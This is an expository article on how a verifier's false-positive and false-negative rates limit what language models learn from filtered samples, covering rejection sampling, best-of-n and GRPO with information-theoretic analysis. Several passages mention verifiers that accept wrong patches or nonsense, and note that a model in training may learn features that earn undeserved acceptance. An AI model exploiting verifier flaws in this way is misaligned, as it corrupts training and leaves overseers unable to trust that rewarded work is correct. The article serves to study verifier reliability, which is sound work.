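# How a verifier's error rates limit what a language model can learn from filtered samples

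## Verifiers, filters and the two kinds of error

A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects a language model's response to a prompt. Developers use verifiers to train language models on their own output. The model writes many responses to a problem, the verifier sorts them, and training makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. Because no human has to grade the responses, developers can run the procedure on millions of them. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced with Tülu 3, a published training recipe. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then made the approach popular.

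A verifier's verdict on whether a response is correct can be wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines the verifier as a function V that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 or 0, and compares it with a hypothetical verifier V* that always returns the right value. V* is usually too expensive to run, or nobody knows how to build it. A false positive occurs when V returns 1 and V* would return 0, and a false negative is the opposite. The developer still has to choose what "correct" means for V*. A lucky guess at the end of faulty reasoning is correct if only the final answer matters, but accepting it is a false positive if the developer also cares about the reasoning.

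### Three kinds of verifier

An answer checker handles problems with short answers, such as a number or a formula. It extracts the final answer from the response, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with a reference answer, using string rules, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Correct answers often fail this comparison for trivial reasons. *TinyV* (2025) lists "f(x)=2x" as an answer that a rule-based checker may reject because the reference has spaces in it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a less trivial example, a problem that asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure. The model answered 0.028672, which exactly equals the reference answer, 448/15625. A rule-based checker and a small language model serving as a second verifier both rejected it, while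 a different checking library accepted it.

How often a verifier rejects correct answers depends heavily on the software. For *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning and ran them through four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one of them, the default configuration of the math-verify library, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. Models do not produce such variants in the same proportions, so these percentages do not carry over directly to a training run. One checker also allowed false positives because it accepted any number within one part in ten thousand of the reference, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

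Rule-based answer checkers, however, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three such checkers on a set of general-science questions. Of the responses they accepted, 98% to 100% were correct, but they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct responses.

Unit tests do the same job for computer programs. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, and the verifier accepts the program if it passes every test. The verifier accepts a wrong program when no test triggers its bug, and rejects a correct one when a test is faulty. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests in CodeContests, a large public collection of competitive programming problems, using 1.72 million contestant submissions already marked as correct or incorrect. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems examined,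 the tests rejected at least nine in ten correct submissions. Some test inputs broke the problem's own rules, for instance by supplying a graph with a cycle when the problem allowed only graphs without cycles. Other tests accepted only one output although the problem allowed several.

Tests for larger software tasks can go wrong in more ways. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a working fix that calls the function something else fails before the tests run. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found material flaws in the tests or the problem description of 59.4% of them. It had picked problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower. In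 a follow-up audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, its suggested replacement, are also broken. The tests on SWE-bench Verified also accept some wrong fixes. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

A language model acting as judge reads the response, usually next to a reference answer, and returns a verdict. It can recognise an equivalent answer in a format that no programmer foresaw, but it can also accept nonsense. In one study in the survey, judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. Cai and colleagues report that their small verifier model accepted a string of empty answer boxes when the reference answer was −50, though the rule-based checker rejected it. Judges can also be too strict. In one calibration study in the survey,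 AceMath-7B-RM, a language model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of the incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

### Four uses of a verdict

In rejection sampling, the model produces responses and the developer keeps only those the verifier accepts. The developer can stop at the first accepted response if they need a single answer, or keep sampling and collect every accepted response to build a dataset.

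Best-of-n takes a fixed number of responses, n, and keeps the one the verifier ranks highest. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking, which compares candidates with one another, from verification, which tests each candidate alone against a standard of correctness. If the verifier can only accept or reject, many candidates tie, and the choice among the accepted ones has to be random.

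Neither procedure changes the model, but fine-tuning on accepted samples does. The developer trains the model to make each accepted response more probable and discards the rejected ones. The developer can then repeat the process with samples from the fine-tuned model.

Reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards uses the rejected responses as well. In the widely used method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a training step runs as follows. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the verifier gives each a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which yields the response's advantage:

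Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

It then adjusts the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable. If the verifier accepts one response out of four, the mean reward is 0.25, and subtracting it leaves 0.75 for the accepted response and −0.25 for each of the others. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives about 1.73 and −0.58. If the verifier accepts all four, or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The scale of the rewards does not affect the advantages. Wang and colleagues gave +1 to a program that passed all its tests and −1 to any other, which produces the same advantages as 1 and 0.

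### Counting errors in 1,000 responses

Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses to a prompt and 200 of them are correct. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct responses and 10% of the incorrect ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Incorrect responses | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The base rate p is the probability that an unfiltered response is correct, here 0.2. It depends on the model and the prompt. The verifier has a true positive rate T, the probability that it accepts a correct response (180/200 = 0.9), and a false positive rate F, the probability that it accepts an incorrect one (80/800 = 0.1). Its false negative rate is 1 − T, here 0.1.

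The other quantities follow from these three. The acceptance rate is the share of all responses that the verifier accepts:

a = Tp + F(1 − p) = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, Tp/a = 180/260, or 69%. Almost a third of the filtered set is wrong even though the verifier is right nine times out of ten on both kinds of response. This happens because incorrect responses outnumber correct ones four to one before filtering, so accepting even a small fraction of them adds many errors to the set.

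Youden's index, J = T − F, is 0.8 here. It equals 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect responses at the same rate. A negative J means that the verifier accepts incorrect responses at a higher rate than correct ones, and a developer who knew this could do better by reversing every verdict. The likelihood ratio, T/F, is 9, which is the factor by which an acceptance multiplies the odds that a response is correct. The odds were 0.25 (200 to 800) before the check and are 2.25 (180 to 80) among accepted responses.

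Published error rates vary in their names and denominators, so they need to be compared with care. T is also called "recall" or "sensitivity". *AetherCode* (2025), a programming benchmark, grades its tests by T and by the true negative rate, the share of incorrect solutions that the tests reject, which is 1 − F. Cai and colleagues write ρ₀ for F and ρ₁ for 1 − T. Differences in denominator are harder to spot. *TinyV* examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Xin calls a figure near 38% a false negative rate, but the share of rejected responses that are correct is not 1 − T. In the table above, 20 of the 740 rejected responses are correct, or 2.7%, while the false negative rate is 10%. A third convention divides by all responses. Cai and colleagues report 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for a judge on the MATH-500 benchmark,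 but these are shares of all 500 items, so they can't be used as F and 1 − T.

Precision also changes with the model, even when the verifier stays the same. If T remains 0.9 and F remains 0.1 but only 20 of the 1,000 responses are correct, the verifier accepts 18 correct responses and 98 incorrect ones, and precision falls to 16%. With 800 correct responses, it would be 97%. J and the likelihood ratio stay the same in both cases. The very high precision of the rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* therefore partly reflects the model whose responses they checked, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. A weaker model would lower their precision unless F is exactly zero.

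These measures can also rank two verifiers in opposite orders. Suppose a stricter verifier than the one in the table has T = 0.5 and F = 0.02. Of the same 1,000 responses, it accepts 100 correct ones and 16 incorrect ones. Its precision is 86%, against 69% for the verifier in the table, and its likelihood ratio is 25, against 9. But its J is only 0.48, against 0.8, and it rejects half of the correct responses. Someone who wants a clean dataset and is able to sample more responses would presumably choose the stricter verifier. It is much less obvious that the stricter verifier is also better for reinforcement learning, where a rejected correct response counts against the model.

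Researchers have not settled which of these numbers measures what a training procedure gains from its verifier, or whether the answer depends on the procedure. Gupta and Joshi list this among their open disagreements: practitioners are advised to put precision first, but also to maximise J instead of precision alone. Other candidates include mutual information, the average number of bits by which a verdict reduces uncertainty about correctness. When the verifier produces a graded score, the developer can move the acceptance threshold to choose among many pairs of T and F, which form the ROC curve. The choice of measure then determines which pair the developer picks.

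### Random and systematic errors

Two verifiers with identical T and F can make very different mistakes. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on the prompt or anything else about the response. Researchers produce such errors deliberately, for instance by using a random number generator to change 20% of a perfect verifier's rejections to acceptances. If each check draws a new random number, the same wrong response may pass one check and fail the next.

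A systematic error recurs whenever the prompt or the response has a particular property. The checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 will do so every time. Xin tested it on 1,287 answers that were each off by one, and it accepted 16.0% of them. That figure is an average over two groups. The checker accepted none of the wrong answers when the reference was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more. F for this type of mistake would therefore be 0 on a problem set with only small answers and 1 on a set with only large ones. T also varies between problems in the CodeContests collection, where an average over all problems would not show that thousands of them have tests that reject nearly every correct program.

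Most of the errors described above are systematic, because a deterministic program always returns the same verdict for the same response. According to OpenAI, some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version. If those settings vary between runs, the resulting errors are close to random. But random errors appear mainly in theory and in experiments that inject them. Cai and colleagues assume random errors in their mathematical model, but they acknowledge that real verifiers violate this assumption and treat their two error rates as "effective" rates, meaning averages.

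The distinction matters for training because training changes the model's responses. If the verifier's errors are random, T and F stay the same throughout training, so a calculation from p, T and F remains valid as long as p is updated. If the errors are systematic, T and F are averages over the responses the model currently writes. They can drift as the model learns to avoid formats that trigger a rejection, or to produce features that trigger an undeserved acceptance. The calculation is then exact only for the responses on which T and F were measured.

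## How much one verdict says about correctness

In communication theory, a noisy binary channel takes in a 0 or a 1 and puts out a 0 or a 1, with a fixed probability of error for each input. A verifier is such a channel. Its input is whether a response is correct, its output is a verdict, and T and F are the probabilities that it accepts a correct response and an incorrect one. Cai and colleagues define their verifier this way. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gave a way to measure, in bits, how much the output of such a channel reveals about the input.

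Much of the applied work on yes/no channels comes from medicine, where a test result takes the place of the verdict. Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti (2022), in *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement*, trace the idea to a 1971 paper by Good and Card, who described the patient and the doctor as a communication channel. They explain that the idea is appealing because doctors usually describe a test by two numbers, its sensitivity (T) and its specificity (1 − F), and neither ranks tests on its own. Choosing between two verifiers presents the same problem.

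### Uncertainty before and after the verdict

Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, starts from the surprisal of an event, which is −log₂ x bits if the event had probability x. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain event has none. Entropy is the average surprisal. A response is correct with probability p and incorrect with probability 1 − p, so the entropy of its correctness is

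h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a response's correctness is 1 bit when the probability p that it is correct is 0.5, 0.72 bits when p is 0.2, and 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, because the outcome is then certain. Recording which of 1,000 responses are correct takes 1,000 bits if each response is marked with a one or a zero. If p is 0.2, an ideal code needs only about 722 bits on average, because most responses are wrong and the code can use that to shorten the record.

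The mutual information I between correctness and verdict is the average amount by which the verdict reduces this entropy. For the verifier from the earlier table, p = 0.2, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1. It accepts 26% of responses, and 69.2% of those are correct, which leaves an entropy of h(0.692) = 0.890 bits. It rejects the other 74%, of which 2.7% are correct, which leaves 0.179 bits. The weighted average is 0.364 bits. The entropy before the verdict was 0.722 bits, so I = 0.358 bits, or about half of the initial entropy.

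An acceptance in this example actually increases the uncertainty, from 0.722 to 0.890 bits. Before the check the response was probably wrong, and now it is closer to a toss-up. The acceptance is still informative, because it moves the probability a long way. Benish therefore measures the information in a single result by relative entropy, which compares the probabilities after the result with those before it and is never negative:

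D = Σ (probability after) × log₂(probability after / probability before)

The sum runs over the possible states, here correct and incorrect. By this measure, an acceptance provides 0.816 bits and a rejection 0.197 bits. Weighting them by 0.26 and 0.74 gives the same average as before, 0.358 bits, although the two measures differ for individual verdicts.

### The formula for mutual information

Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that the verdict reveals as much about correctness as correctness reveals about the verdict. This gives a shorter derivation, which needs only elementary algebra. The verdict is an acceptance with probability a, so its entropy is h(a). If the response is known to be correct, the verifier accepts it with probability T, and the remaining entropy of the verdict is h(T). If the response is known to be incorrect, the remaining entropy is h(F). Subtracting the average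 of the two gives

I = h(a) − p·h(T) − (1 − p)·h(F)

For the verifier above, h(0.26) is 0.827 and both h(0.9) and h(0.1) are 0.469, so I is again 0.358 bits.

The formula holds for any table that counts how many correct and incorrect responses a checker accepted and rejected. It therefore applies even when the checker's errors are purely systematic rather than random, but only to the responses in the table.

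Casagrande and colleagues state that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. I is therefore at most h(p), and a verifier reaches this limit only if its verdict determines whether the response is correct. Even a perfect verifier conveys only 0.08 bits per response on a prompt that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, compared with one bit on a prompt it solves half the time. I is also at most h(a), so a verifier that accepts one response in a hundred conveys at most 0.08 bits per response, whatever the base rate.

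If p is strictly between 0 and 1, I is zero exactly when J is zero. This is because h is strictly concave, so its value at a weighted average of two different points is larger than the same weighted average of its values at those points. The acceptance rate a = pT + (1 − p)F is a weighted average of T and F, so h(a) is larger than p·h(T) + (1 − p)·h(F) unless T = F.

The sign of J, however, does not affect I. A verifier with T = 0.1 and F = 0.9 conveys as much information as one with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, because reversing the verdicts of one gives the other. Cai and colleagues point out that the developer needs a calibration set, a sample of responses with known correctness, to tell whether the verdicts are reversed. If they are, a training algorithm that uses them unchanged would favor incorrect responses, even though the verdicts still carry 0.358 bits.

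Mutual information also doesn't measure what is at stake. Benish points out that news of the death of a patient who had a 50% chance of survival contains as much information, in this sense, as the result of a coin toss. Good and Card originally wanted to maximise the expected utility of a diagnosis, but they proposed information measures as "quasi-utilities" because real utilities are hard to estimate. For a verifier, mutual information measures how well the verdicts separate correct responses from incorrect ones, but not how much damage an accepted error does in a particular training procedure.

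### Why accuracy and Youden's index are not enough

A verifier's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right, pT + (1 − p)(1 − F). Choosing between verifiers by accuracy can favor a useless one. If only 5% of responses are correct, a program that rejects everything is 95% accurate, but its T and F are both zero, so J and I are zero as well. A verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 is only 90% accurate on the same responses, yet it conveys 0.115 of the available 0.286 bits.

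Youden's index avoids this mistake. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) credits the index to a 1950 paper by Youden and describes it as a checker's net discriminative power. But because the index is the same at every base rate, it can't measure how informative a verdict is on a particular prompt.

Two hypothetical verifiers, A and B, both have a J of 0.5. A accepts half of the correct responses and no incorrect ones (T = 0.5, F = 0). B accepts all of the correct responses and half of the incorrect ones (T = 1, F = 0.5). The formula gives the following values in bits.

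| Base rate p | Upper limit h(p) | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.186 | 0.093 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.093 | 0.186 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

At p = 0.1, a verdict from A conveys twice as much about correctness as one from B, and at p = 0.9 it conveys half as much. For example, of 1,000 responses at p = 0.1, 100 are correct. Verifier A accepts 50 of these and no incorrect responses, so an acceptance is conclusive. It rejects the other 950 responses, of which 50 are correct, so a rejected response still has a 5% chance of being correct. Verifier B rejects 450 incorrect responses and no correct ones, so a rejection is also conclusive, but it only confirms what was already likely. B accepts the other 550 responses, of which 100 are correct, so an accepted response has only an 18% chance of being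 correct.

Medical researchers noticed this dependence on the base rate and tried to remove it. Casagrande and colleagues report that Diamond and others compared tests for coronary artery disease by averaging mutual information over all possible base rates. Benish describes channel capacity, which is the largest value that mutual information takes at any base rate. Each method produces a single number from T and F alone, but that number is the same for A and B. The averages are equal because the values for B are those for A in reverse order. Both verifiers also have a capacity of 0.322 bits, which A reaches at p = 0.4 and B at p = 0.6. A developer who knows roughly how often the model succeeds on a set of prompts would do better to put that base rate into the formula.

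Mutual information agrees with J on the two verifiers that precision and J ranked in opposite orders. At p = 0.2, the formula gives 0.205 bits per verdict for the strict verifier (T = 0.5, F = 0.02), which had the higher precision, and 0.358 bits for the more lenient one (T = 0.9, F = 0.1). The strict verifier scores lower because mutual information also accounts for rejections, which precision ignores, and the strict verifier rejects half of all correct responses.

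### False positives on hard prompts, false negatives on easy ones

On a hard prompt, where p is low, a given false positive rate produces many more errors than an equal false negative rate. At p = 0.1, a verdict from the verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 conveys 0.211 bits. Raising F by ten percentage points adds 90 false positives per 1,000 responses and lowers I to 0.145 bits. Lowering T by ten points adds only 10 false negatives and lowers I to 0.163 bits. On an easy prompt with p = 0.9, these figures swap, so lowering T reduces I more than raising F does.

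On the hard prompt, each false negative removes more information than each false positive. Ten false negatives remove 0.048 bits, while 90 false positives remove 0.066. The false positives remove more in total because there are nine times as many.

For very hard prompts, the formula simplifies. When p is small compared with F, expanding it in powers of p leaves, to first order,

I ≈ p × [T log₂(T/F) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − F))]

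The expression in brackets is the relative entropy between the verdicts on correct responses and those on incorrect ones, and it contains the logarithm of the likelihood ratio T/F. For T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 it equals 2.54 bits. Halving the false positive rate to 0.05 raises it to 3.43 bits, while halving the false negative rate to 0.05 raises it only to 2.88. As F approaches zero, the expression grows without limit and the approximation breaks down, although I stays below h(p). The likelihood ratio doesn't determine the expression's value alone. The strict verifier has a likelihood ratio of 25, compared with 9 for the lenient one, but its value is only 1.84 bits, because it rejects half of the correct responses and a rejection is less informative than an acceptance.

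The rule that false positives do more harm on hard prompts has exceptions. Verifier B never rejects a correct response, so a rejection proves that the response is incorrect. At p = 0.1, I is 0.093 bits for B. If B starts to reject 10% of correct responses, its rejections no longer prove this, and I falls to 0.048 bits. Raising F from 0.5 to 0.6 instead lowers I only to 0.069 bits. The rule is therefore safest for verifiers whose two error rates are similar, or for choosing between two verifiers whose error rates are swapped, such as A and B.

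Real verifiers can be nearly as lopsided as A. In the calibration study that Gupta and Joshi report, the strict judge AceMath-7B-RM had T = 0.608 and F = 0.020. If those rates held at every base rate, a verdict would convey 0.174 bits at p = 0.1, 0.344 at p = 0.5 and 0.109 at p = 0.9, while J would remain 0.588. The study's incorrect responses were artificially corrupted text, so the rates on a model's own mistakes may well differ.

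### An approximation for weak signals

For verifiers that are only slightly better than chance, a simpler formula shows how information depends on J. It uses the correlation φ between verdict and correctness, both coded as 0 or 1. A response is both correct and accepted with probability pT, so the covariance is pT − pa = p(1 − p)J. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

φ = J √(p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a)))

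The approximation comes from a Taylor expansion of h around the acceptance rate a:

h(x) ≈ h(a) + h′(a)(x − a) − (x − a)² / (2 ln 2 · a(1 − a))

Substitute T for x with weight p, and F for x with weight 1 − p. The linear terms cancel, because a is the weighted average of T and F. The distances are T − a = (1 − p)J and F − a = −pJ, so the squared terms add up to p(1 − p)J². The formula for I then becomes

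I ≈ J² p(1 − p) / (2 ln 2 · a(1 − a)) = φ² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 φ²

With T = 0.6, F = 0.4 and p = 0.5, φ is 0.2. The approximation gives 0.0289 bits, and the exact value is 0.0290. The approximation is still usable for some strong verifiers. With T = 0.9, F = 0.1 and p = 0.2, it gives 0.384 bits, and the exact value is 0.358.

Because of the square, the information in a verdict falls faster than J. At p = 0.5, a perfect verifier conveys 1 bit per response, while a verifier with T = 0.75 and F = 0.25 has half the J but conveys only 0.19 bits. With T = 0.6 and F = 0.4, J is 0.2, and the developer needs about 34 verdicts on different responses to collect one bit. In reinforcement learning, φ also acts as a signal-to-noise ratio for the gradient.

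The approximation fails when T or F is far from a, because h bends sharply there. For verifier A at p = 0.1, the acceptance rate is 0.05, T is 0.5, and F is 0, where h is infinitely steep. The approximation gives 0.342 bits, almost twice the true 0.186. For B at the same base rate, it gives 0.066 bits instead of 0.093. It ranks the two verifiers correctly but gives a ratio of more than five to one between them, when the true ratio is two to one. For a perfect verifier, φ is always 1, so the approximation gives 0.72 bits at every base rate, including p = 0.01, where any verdict can convey at most 0.08.

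A small J does not guarantee a good approximation either. A verifier that accepts 1% of correct responses and no incorrect ones has a J of 0.01, but an acceptance still proves that the response is correct. At p = 0.5, its verdict conveys 0.0050 bits, while the approximation gives 0.0036. "Weak" has to mean that neither verdict changes the odds of correctness very much.

### Varied verdicts are not necessarily informative

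The entropy of the verdict, h(a), measures how unpredictable the verdicts are. It is the sum of I and the noise term p·h(T) + (1 − p)·h(F). For a perfect verifier, the noise term is zero and h(a) equals I. For a verifier that tosses a fair coin, h(a) is 1 bit, which comes entirely from the noise term.

Errors can therefore make verdicts more varied but less informative. Suppose a perfect verifier checks responses of which 10% are correct (p = 0.1). Each verdict has an entropy of 0.469 bits, all of which is information about correctness. If the verifier instead accepts 20% of the incorrect responses as well, the acceptance rate rises from 10% to 28% and the entropy rises to 0.855 bits, but the information about correctness falls to 0.206 bits.

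In GRPO, a group of responses with identical verdicts produces no update. In groups of eight, the size Cai and colleagues use, the perfect verifier returns mixed verdicts for 57% of groups at p = 0.1. With the added false positives, the share rises to 93%. The extra updates might look like an improvement in a training log, although each verdict conveys less than half as much about correctness as the perfect verifier's. If the model never solves a prompt, a perfect verifier rejects every response and the model learns nothing from it. A verifier with false positives still returns mixed verdicts on that prompt, but the differences between them are all noise because h(p) is zero.

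### Two measured verifiers on MATH-500

Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with a language model acting as verifier on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to the 500 problems of MATH-500. The rule-based checker produced 52 false negatives and no false positives, while the model verifier produced 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. The paper reports these counts as shares of all 500 items, which gives 10.4% and 0% for the checker and 16.2% and 33.6% for the model. Gupta and Joshi repeat the percentages in their survey without stating the denominator. The error rates in the formula are the false negative share divided by p and the false positive share divided by 1 − p.

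The paper doesn't report p for these responses, so converting its published percentages to T and F requires an assumption. At p = 0.5, the rule-based checker has T = 0.792 and F = 0, and it conveys 0.60 bits per verdict. The model verifier has T = 0.676 and F = 0.672. It accepts correct and incorrect responses at almost the same rate, so J is 0.004 and each verdict conveys almost no information. Mistaking the published percentages for 1 − T and F would give 0.75 and 0.20 bits, which would make the model verifier seem somewhat informative.

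No value of p raises its J far above zero. As a function of p, J is 1 − 0.162/p − 0.336/(1 − p), which peaks at 0.035 when p is about 0.41. Even at that peak, a verdict conveys less than a thousandth of a bit. J is negative when p is below about 0.32 or above about 0.51. Cai and colleagues also report that the untrained model scores 52.0% on MATH-500, which would put J at −0.01. If that score came from a rule-based checker that misses correct answers at the same rate, the true p would be nearer 0.62, and J would be −0.15. A developer who knew this and reversed the verdicts would gain about 0.03 bits from each. Under all of these assumptions, a verdict from the rule-based checker conveys about 0.6 bits.

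Both results pool 500 different problems, and pooling can distort them. For example, suppose a perfect verifier judges two kinds of prompt in equal numbers, one that the model solves 1% of the time and one that it solves 99% of the time. The pooled base rate is 0.5, so the formula gives 1 bit per verdict, but within each prompt a verdict conveys only 0.08 bits. The rest is information about which prompts are easy, which a method such as GRPO cannot use because it compares responses to the same prompt. When T and F are the same for every prompt, the pooled value is always at least as high as the average within prompts. When they differ between prompts, the pooled value can be too high or too low. A verifier that is lenient on problems the model tends to fail and strict on those it tends to solve could have a pooled J of zero and still separate good responses from bad ones on each problem.

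The model verifier's score of zero therefore seems to warrant some caution, and a training comparison in the same paper supports this. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from a rule-based checker and, separately, from a language model judge. The average score on six mathematical benchmarks rose from 25.2% to 41.1% with the checker and to 29.6% with the judge. The larger gain with the checker fits the information estimates. But on this account, a judge whose verdicts carried no information about correctness should not have taught the model any mathematics, and the score still rose by 4.4 points. The judge's verdicts may have been more informative within prompts than across the pool, its error rates may have shifted as the model changed, or the model may have gained from something other than correct rewards. We can't tell which from the 500 pooled verdicts.

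## Selecting samples with an accept-or-reject verdict

Rejection sampling and best-of-n don't change the model, so p, T and F stay the same for a given prompt however many responses the developer draws. A short calculation then gives the quality of the selected responses and the amount of sampling needed to get them.

### The odds rule

A response is correct and accepted with probability Tp, and incorrect and accepted with probability F(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted response is correct:

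odds after acceptance = (T/F) × p/(1 − p)

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form, and it explains why the precision of the verifier with T/F = 9 fell from 69% at p = 0.2 to 16% at p = 0.02. The verifier's likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, but the prior odds, which depend on the model and the prompt, fall from 0.25 to 0.02.

The rule can also be used in reverse to find how accurate a verifier must be. A precision of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. At p = 0.2, this requires a likelihood ratio of 76, so a verifier with T = 0.9 can accept at most 1.2% of incorrect responses. At p = 0.02, the required ratio rises to 931, and F can be no higher than about 0.1%. Such a low rate is also hard to confirm. If F is 0.1%, a test on 500 incorrect responses will more likely than not find no false positives, and it would often give the same result for a verifier with twice that rate.

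If the verifier's errors are random, a second acceptance of the same response multiplies the odds that it is correct by T/F again. A deterministic verifier repeats its first verdict, so a second check doesn't change the odds.

### What an accepted response costs

If the verifier accepts each response with probability a, the first acceptance comes at attempt k with probability (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹a. Getting one accepted response therefore takes an average of 1/a samples, and as many checks. In the running example (p = 0.2, T = 0.9, F = 0.1), a is 0.26 and the average is 3.8 samples. The imperfect verifier needs fewer samples than a perfect one only because it also accepts some wrong answers; a perfect verifier would need an average of 5, since it would accept only the 20% of responses that are correct.

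A fairer measure of sampling effort is the number of samples needed per correct accepted response, 1/(Tp), which is 5.6 in the example. The stricter verifier from the first section (T = 0.5, F = 0.02) needs 10, or 1.8 times as many, but its precision is 86% instead of 69%. On the harder prompt, with p = 0.02, the lenient verifier still accepts one response in every 8.6, but each correct accepted response takes 56 samples.

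### Success with n samples

Suppose a developer using best-of-n returns a random one of the accepted responses, and counts the attempt as a failure if the verifier accepts none. Choosing at random among the accepted responses is the same as shuffling all n and returning the first accepted one. For the response in position k to be returned and correct, the verifier has to reject the k − 1 before it, and the response itself has to be correct and accepted. The probability of this is (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹Tp. Adding up these probabilities for k from 1 to n gives the probability of success:

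S(n) = (Tp/a) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

The first factor is the precision, and the second is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one response. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula as a special case of one that also covers samples from several models. The table shows S(n) at p = 0.2, next to the probability that at least one of the n responses is correct.

| n | At least one correct | S(n), lenient verifier (T = 0.9, F = 0.1) | S(n), strict verifier (T = 0.5, F = 0.02) |
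|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

As n grows, the model becomes almost certain to write a correct response, but S(n) levels off at the precision. Which verifier is best depends on n. With a single sample, S(1) = Tp, so the false positive rate has no effect. With unlimited samples, only the ratio T/F matters. The lenient verifier has the higher Youden's index and conveys more bits per verdict, but the strict one overtakes it at n = 13, which neither measure can predict because neither depends on n.

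With one sample, the filter in the table lowers the model's success rate from 20% to 18%, because the verifier discards some correct responses and there are no other samples to replace them. Iyengar finds the same effect in data from a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the agent solved 32.5% of the tasks, and filtering its patches through a language model judge lowered this to 25.1%, which implies that the judge accepted about 77% of the correct patches.

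It takes many samples for false positives to do much damage. Iyengar also proves that they lower S(n) by at most nF(1 − p), compared with a verifier that has the same T and no false positives. If F is 0.001, they lower S(100) by less than ten percentage points, even on a prompt where the eventual ceiling is low.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so for a set of prompts the developer has to average S(n) over them. Putting the average p into the formula instead can give a badly wrong answer. On a sample of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly 27% of the time on average. If every problem had p = 0.27, ten attempts would produce at least one correct response on 96% of them. According to Iyengar, the actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

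### When more samples make up for errors

If F is zero, S(n) becomes 1 − (1 − Tp)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows for any T above zero. False negatives then only increase the number of samples needed. The rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* accepted as few as 35% of correct responses, and a checker with that rate needs about three times as many samples as a perfect one. More samples cannot compensate for false positives, because each new sample is as likely to be incorrect as the first.

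When F is above zero, false negatives also lower the ceiling. If T in the running example falls from 0.9 to 0.45, it takes twice as many samples to get a correct accepted response. The likelihood ratio halves too, which lowers the ceiling from 69% to 53%.

Extra samples also don't help if the verifier always rejects a whole class of correct answers. Suppose a verifier never accepts an incorrect response and has an average T of 0.9. If it accepts 90% of correct responses on every prompt, success approaches 100% as samples are added. If it accepts all of them on nine prompts out of ten and none on the tenth, success stops at 90%. Any false positives on the tenth prompt would make the result worse, because a developer who keeps sampling would end up with a wrong answer instead of no answer.

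Stroebl and colleagues note that a verifier could reject every correct solution, but consider it unclear whether this happens in practice. The faulty tests described earlier suggest that it does. A model has no reason to choose the function name `get_annotation`, so the SWE-bench tests that import it may reject every working fix the model writes. The CodeContests tests that reject at least nine in ten correct programs still accept some, but obtaining each accepted correct program takes, on average, at least ten times as many samples as it would if the tests accepted every correct program.

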